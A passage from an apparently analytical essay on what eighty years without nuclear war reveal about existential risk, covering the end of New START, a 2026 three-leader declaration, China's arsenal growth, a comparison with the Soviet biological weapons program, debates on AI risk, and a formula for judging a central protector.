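| The war is full-scale | 25 percent | 10 to 50 percent | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| A full-scale war is existential | 1 percent | 0.05 to 16 percent | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 63 |

The first two factors change the answer by a factor of about five or six, and the third by a factor of about 300. Most of the uncertainty about existential risk would therefore remain even with better estimates of the chance of war. Research on urban fires, emergency food and recovery would reduce it more.

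Years of peace provide no evidence about the third factor, the chance that a full-scale war would be existential. Two people can agree on the chance of war, and so consider 77 years without one equally likely, even if one thinks one full-scale war in ten would be existential and the other thinks one in ten thousand would. The peace is evidence of low existential risk only to the extent that it suggests war is unlikely.

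The record is therefore much better evidence of how states handle the danger of a catastrophic war than of how they handle the danger of extinction. Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back from the destruction of their countries in 1962, two decades before anyone described nuclear winter. Governments have paid little attention to nuclear winter since. According to Scouras, the US Defense Department did not consider it in policy or military planning as of 2019. The department argued that the prospect of nuclear winter helped deterrence by making war more horrific.

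## Whether the record holds for the next century and for other technologies

Forecasts based on the record assume that whatever has made nuclear war more or less likely since 1949 will continue to do so. Another decade of peace would be only weak evidence that this assumption still held. If the annual hazard doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, the chance of a nuclear war over a century would rise from 26 to 45 percent, but the chance of getting through the next ten years without one would fall only from 97 to 94 percent.

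It is therefore better to look at what causes the annual hazard to change. A development raises it by making crises or false alarms more frequent, or by making leaders more likely to fire when one occurs. A development that changes only how destructive a war would be, or only the diplomatic mood, does not raise it.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but kept to the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, and later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not answered the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later, President Trump called the treaty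 "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one, according to DW (2026).

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. There were still no negotiations with Russia or China when the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) came out in December.

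The superpowers have gone without a treaty limiting their long-range weapons before. They had no such limits until 1972, so the record already includes 23 years without them, although the Cuban missile crisis happened in those years. A few hundred more warheads would not make a war look more winnable to a leader who already expects to lose his cities.

How the two countries add warheads could matter more. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that Russia will put more warheads on each missile, and that the United States may do the same and also reactivate empty launchers. A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy silos and is itself a more valuable target, so both sides have more reason to fire first in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda count the spread of such missiles among the most destabilizing developments in nuclear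 forces.

They say the same of the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. Russia has fired conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles, which can also carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. The people under attack cannot tell which kind of warhead is coming until it lands, which creates new opportunities for a false alarm during a war.

### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

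On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints their joint statement in full. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth and last, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

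Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the dialogue and did not mention limits, cuts or treaty talks. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

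Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 on the same view of nuclear war as the Shenzhen declaration. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. In January 2022 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states repeated the sentence and added that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons, which the Shenzhen declaration leaves out. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the 2022 statement. The same words have preceded both disarmament and war, so repeating them shows only a change of mood.

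The promised dialogue could reduce the hazard if it led to practical steps, such as all three countries agreeing to announce missile launches in advance. But the Arms Control Association notes that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

### A third large arsenal and anxious allies

China's build-up is a bigger break with the past than the end of New START. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north, and SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country.

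China's build-up gives the world a third large nuclear force, and with it a third warning system that could mistakenly report an attack. If each system had the same independent chance of starting a war through a false alarm, the third would raise the risk of such a war by half. Believers in deterrence can answer that China would have less reason to fire early if it were confident it could retaliate after an attack. But silos are fixed targets, so a government that relies on them is under more pressure to launch on warning than one that relies on submarines. On balance, the build-up probably raises the hazard, mainly because it could turn a war over Taiwan into a nuclear war between two countries with large arsenals.

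American allies are also reconsidering their position. Britain plans to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, and Germany and other European states want sharing arrangements with France and Britain as well. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said France would stop publishing their number.

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *美国“核保护伞”松动？* that nine countries, including Germany and Greece, have joined a French deterrence scheme. It also reports that Finland and Lithuania have moved closer to lifting their bans on hosting nuclear weapons, and that Japan's prime minister has not ruled out changing her country's policy against having them. None of these steps is a decision to build a bomb.

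Nuclear sharing leaves the decision to fire with a state that already has nuclear weapons, so it adds no decision-maker. It may also reduce the demand for new arsenals, as West Germany's seat in NATO's nuclear planning group did in the 1960s. If Japan and South Korea built their own weapons, the change would be much larger. There would be eleven nuclear-armed states, forming 55 pairs instead of today's 36, and some of the new pairs would be neighbors with serious disputes.

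### Smaller stockpiles and eighty years of practice

The fall in stockpiles since 1986 makes the worst possible war less destructive but does little to prevent one from starting. Kristensen and Korda expect the decline to end soon, because Russia and the United States are dismantling fewer retired warheads each year and new ones are entering service faster.

Practice matters more for the annual hazard. Officers have learned to wait for a second type of sensor to confirm an alarm before believing it, engineers have improved the locks, and governments have learned to warn each other. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States about half an hour before it first fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, through a channel the two countries had set up in the 1980s.

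Most experience in managing nuclear crises belongs to the United States and Russia. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. No leader now in power has handled a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and practice can also make people complacent.

The annual hazard is probably higher now than in the two decades after the Cold War, but not clearly higher than the average since 1949, because that average includes the missile crisis. A range of 0.1 to 1 percent a year for any nuclear war is therefore still a reasonable starting point for the next few decades, though there is more reason to raise it than to lower it. It is a much weaker guide to the end of the century, when there may be more nuclear-armed states and weapons not yet designed.

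### What made nuclear weapons manageable

Applying the record to another technology also assumes that the new danger resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that kept them under control. Scarce materials and high costs helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low and gave inspectors and spies something to look for. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed more than 100,000 people. Deterrence depended on different features: governments own all the weapons, an attacked country can usually tell who fired, and it can threaten to retaliate. Biological weapons have most of these features only weakly.

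| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Uranium or plutonium from large, specialized plants | Microbes that grow from a small sample in ordinary equipment |
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Potentially much less, though a military arsenal is expensive |
| Ownership | Only governments have ever had them | Mostly governments, but small groups have tried |
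| Attribution | A missile's launch point usually reveals the attacker | An outbreak can look natural, and tracing it can take years |
| Retaliation | Credible against a known state | Hard to threaten when the attacker may stay unknown |

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, and then broke it. From about 1973 it expanded its weapons program behind Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medicines. The program employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, though they had ended their program in 1969.

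In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and he ordered an end to the program, but Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories.

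Satellites could photograph Soviet biological weapons plants, as they could nuclear ones, but a biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from above. This helped the Soviet Union hide the size of its program from the United States for more than fifteen years. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch a cheater.

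No state is known to have used the Soviet biological weapons, but this peaceful outcome is weak evidence of good management because governments had other reasons for restraint. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own people, and any state caught using them risked nuclear retaliation.

Neither restraint works well against a small group that does not fear death or expects to stay hidden. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect. Lack of skill has been a better protection. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, but it used a harmless strain. This protection will weaken if the skills become easier to acquire.

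### Two camps on artificial intelligence

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that colleagues who disagreed about the danger of AI also disagreed about nuclear history. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Shlegeris, 2020) describes two camps. The first, which he leans toward, sees a mess of near misses and reckless decisions, and concludes that people probably can't be trusted with very dangerous technology. The second points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon or set one off by accident since 1945. Members of the first camp tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 percent, and members of the second at 1 to 10 percent.

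The optimists argue that a pessimist in 1945 would have lost money betting on nuclear attacks. Shlegeris grants this, but thinks the pessimist would have won most bets on whether governments would do reckless things. If the pessimist had given the peace that followed a 30 percent chance and an optimist had given it 90 percent, the peace would favor the optimist by 3 to 1. But if a government did something reckless that the pessimist had thought 30 percent likely and the optimist 5 percent, that would favor the pessimist by 6 to 1, more than canceling the optimist's lead.

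Both sides are choosing their odds after the fact. The optimists reply that writers at the time, such as Bertrand Russell, seemed to give peace a far lower chance than 30 percent, and Shlegeris concedes this. The optimists also say that only the bet on nuclear attacks concerned the outcome that matters.

A commenter who sides mostly with the optimists thinks some unknown filter prevents the worst failures. If the filter is the caution people show when they can see a disaster coming, it might work for AI too, provided they see the danger in time. If it is scarce uranium and the fear of retaliation, there is no reason to expect it to work for AI. Training the most advanced AI systems takes costly chips and large data centers, which are easier to find than a small laboratory, but private companies own most of them, and anyone can copy a published model. Retaliation also cannot deter an accident.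 The nuclear record by itself therefore supports neither camp's figures for AI.

### Comparing the risk with and without a central protector

People who want a central protector argue that the danger never ends while independent states hold the weapons. Whether a protector would be safer depends on three quantities:

- *H* is the chance of an existential catastrophe per century without a protector.
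- *F* is the chance per century with one, including the chance that it fails or falls into civil war.
- *T* is the one-time risk of creating it, for example because some states fight to stop it.

Over *n* centuries the total risk is about *nH* without a protector and *T* + *nF* with one. (Adding the risks like this is accurate enough while they are small.) The protector lowers the total only if:

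*n*(*H* − *F*) > *T*

Suppose *H* is 0.1 percent, Toby Ord's figure for nuclear war alone. If a protector would halve that risk but creating the protector carried a 1 percent risk, it would take more than 20 centuries for the reduction in risk to outweigh the risk of creating it.

| *H* per century | *F* per century | *T* | Time needed to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.05 percent | 1 percent | More than 20 centuries |
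| 0.1 percent | 0 | 1 percent | More than 10 centuries |
| 0.1 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.1 percent | More than 2 centuries |
| 5 percent | 2.5 percent | 1 percent | More than 40 years |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent or more | Any | Never |

The nuclear record is evidence only about *H*. Nobody has observed *F*, because no central protector has ever existed. Nobody has observed *T*, because the 1946 plans failed before any government gave up a weapon. Even correct estimates of the chance of nuclear war would therefore not show whether a protector would be safer.

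The nuclear record covers only part of *H*, too. A central protector would also stop biological weapons and any other technology able to destroy civilization, so *H* has to include those dangers. If they raise *H* to 5 percent a century, as in the fourth row, the case for a protector becomes much stronger, but that figure would have to come from evidence about those technologies. A lasting world tyranny does not count as an existential catastrophe here, so anyone who thinks it would be as bad would need to add its probability to *F*.

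The formula also assumes that *H* and *F* stay constant. If independent states keep reducing the danger, a protector may never make up for the risk of creating it. For example, if the difference between *H* and *F* starts at 0.05 percentage points and halves every century, the protector could never reduce the risk by more than 0.1 points in total. That is a tenth of *T* if *T* is 1 percent.

Governments could also create a protector later. With the figures in the first row, each century of delay would add 0.05 percentage points of risk, so waiting a century would be worthwhile if it let them reduce *T* from 1 percent to less than 0.95 percent.
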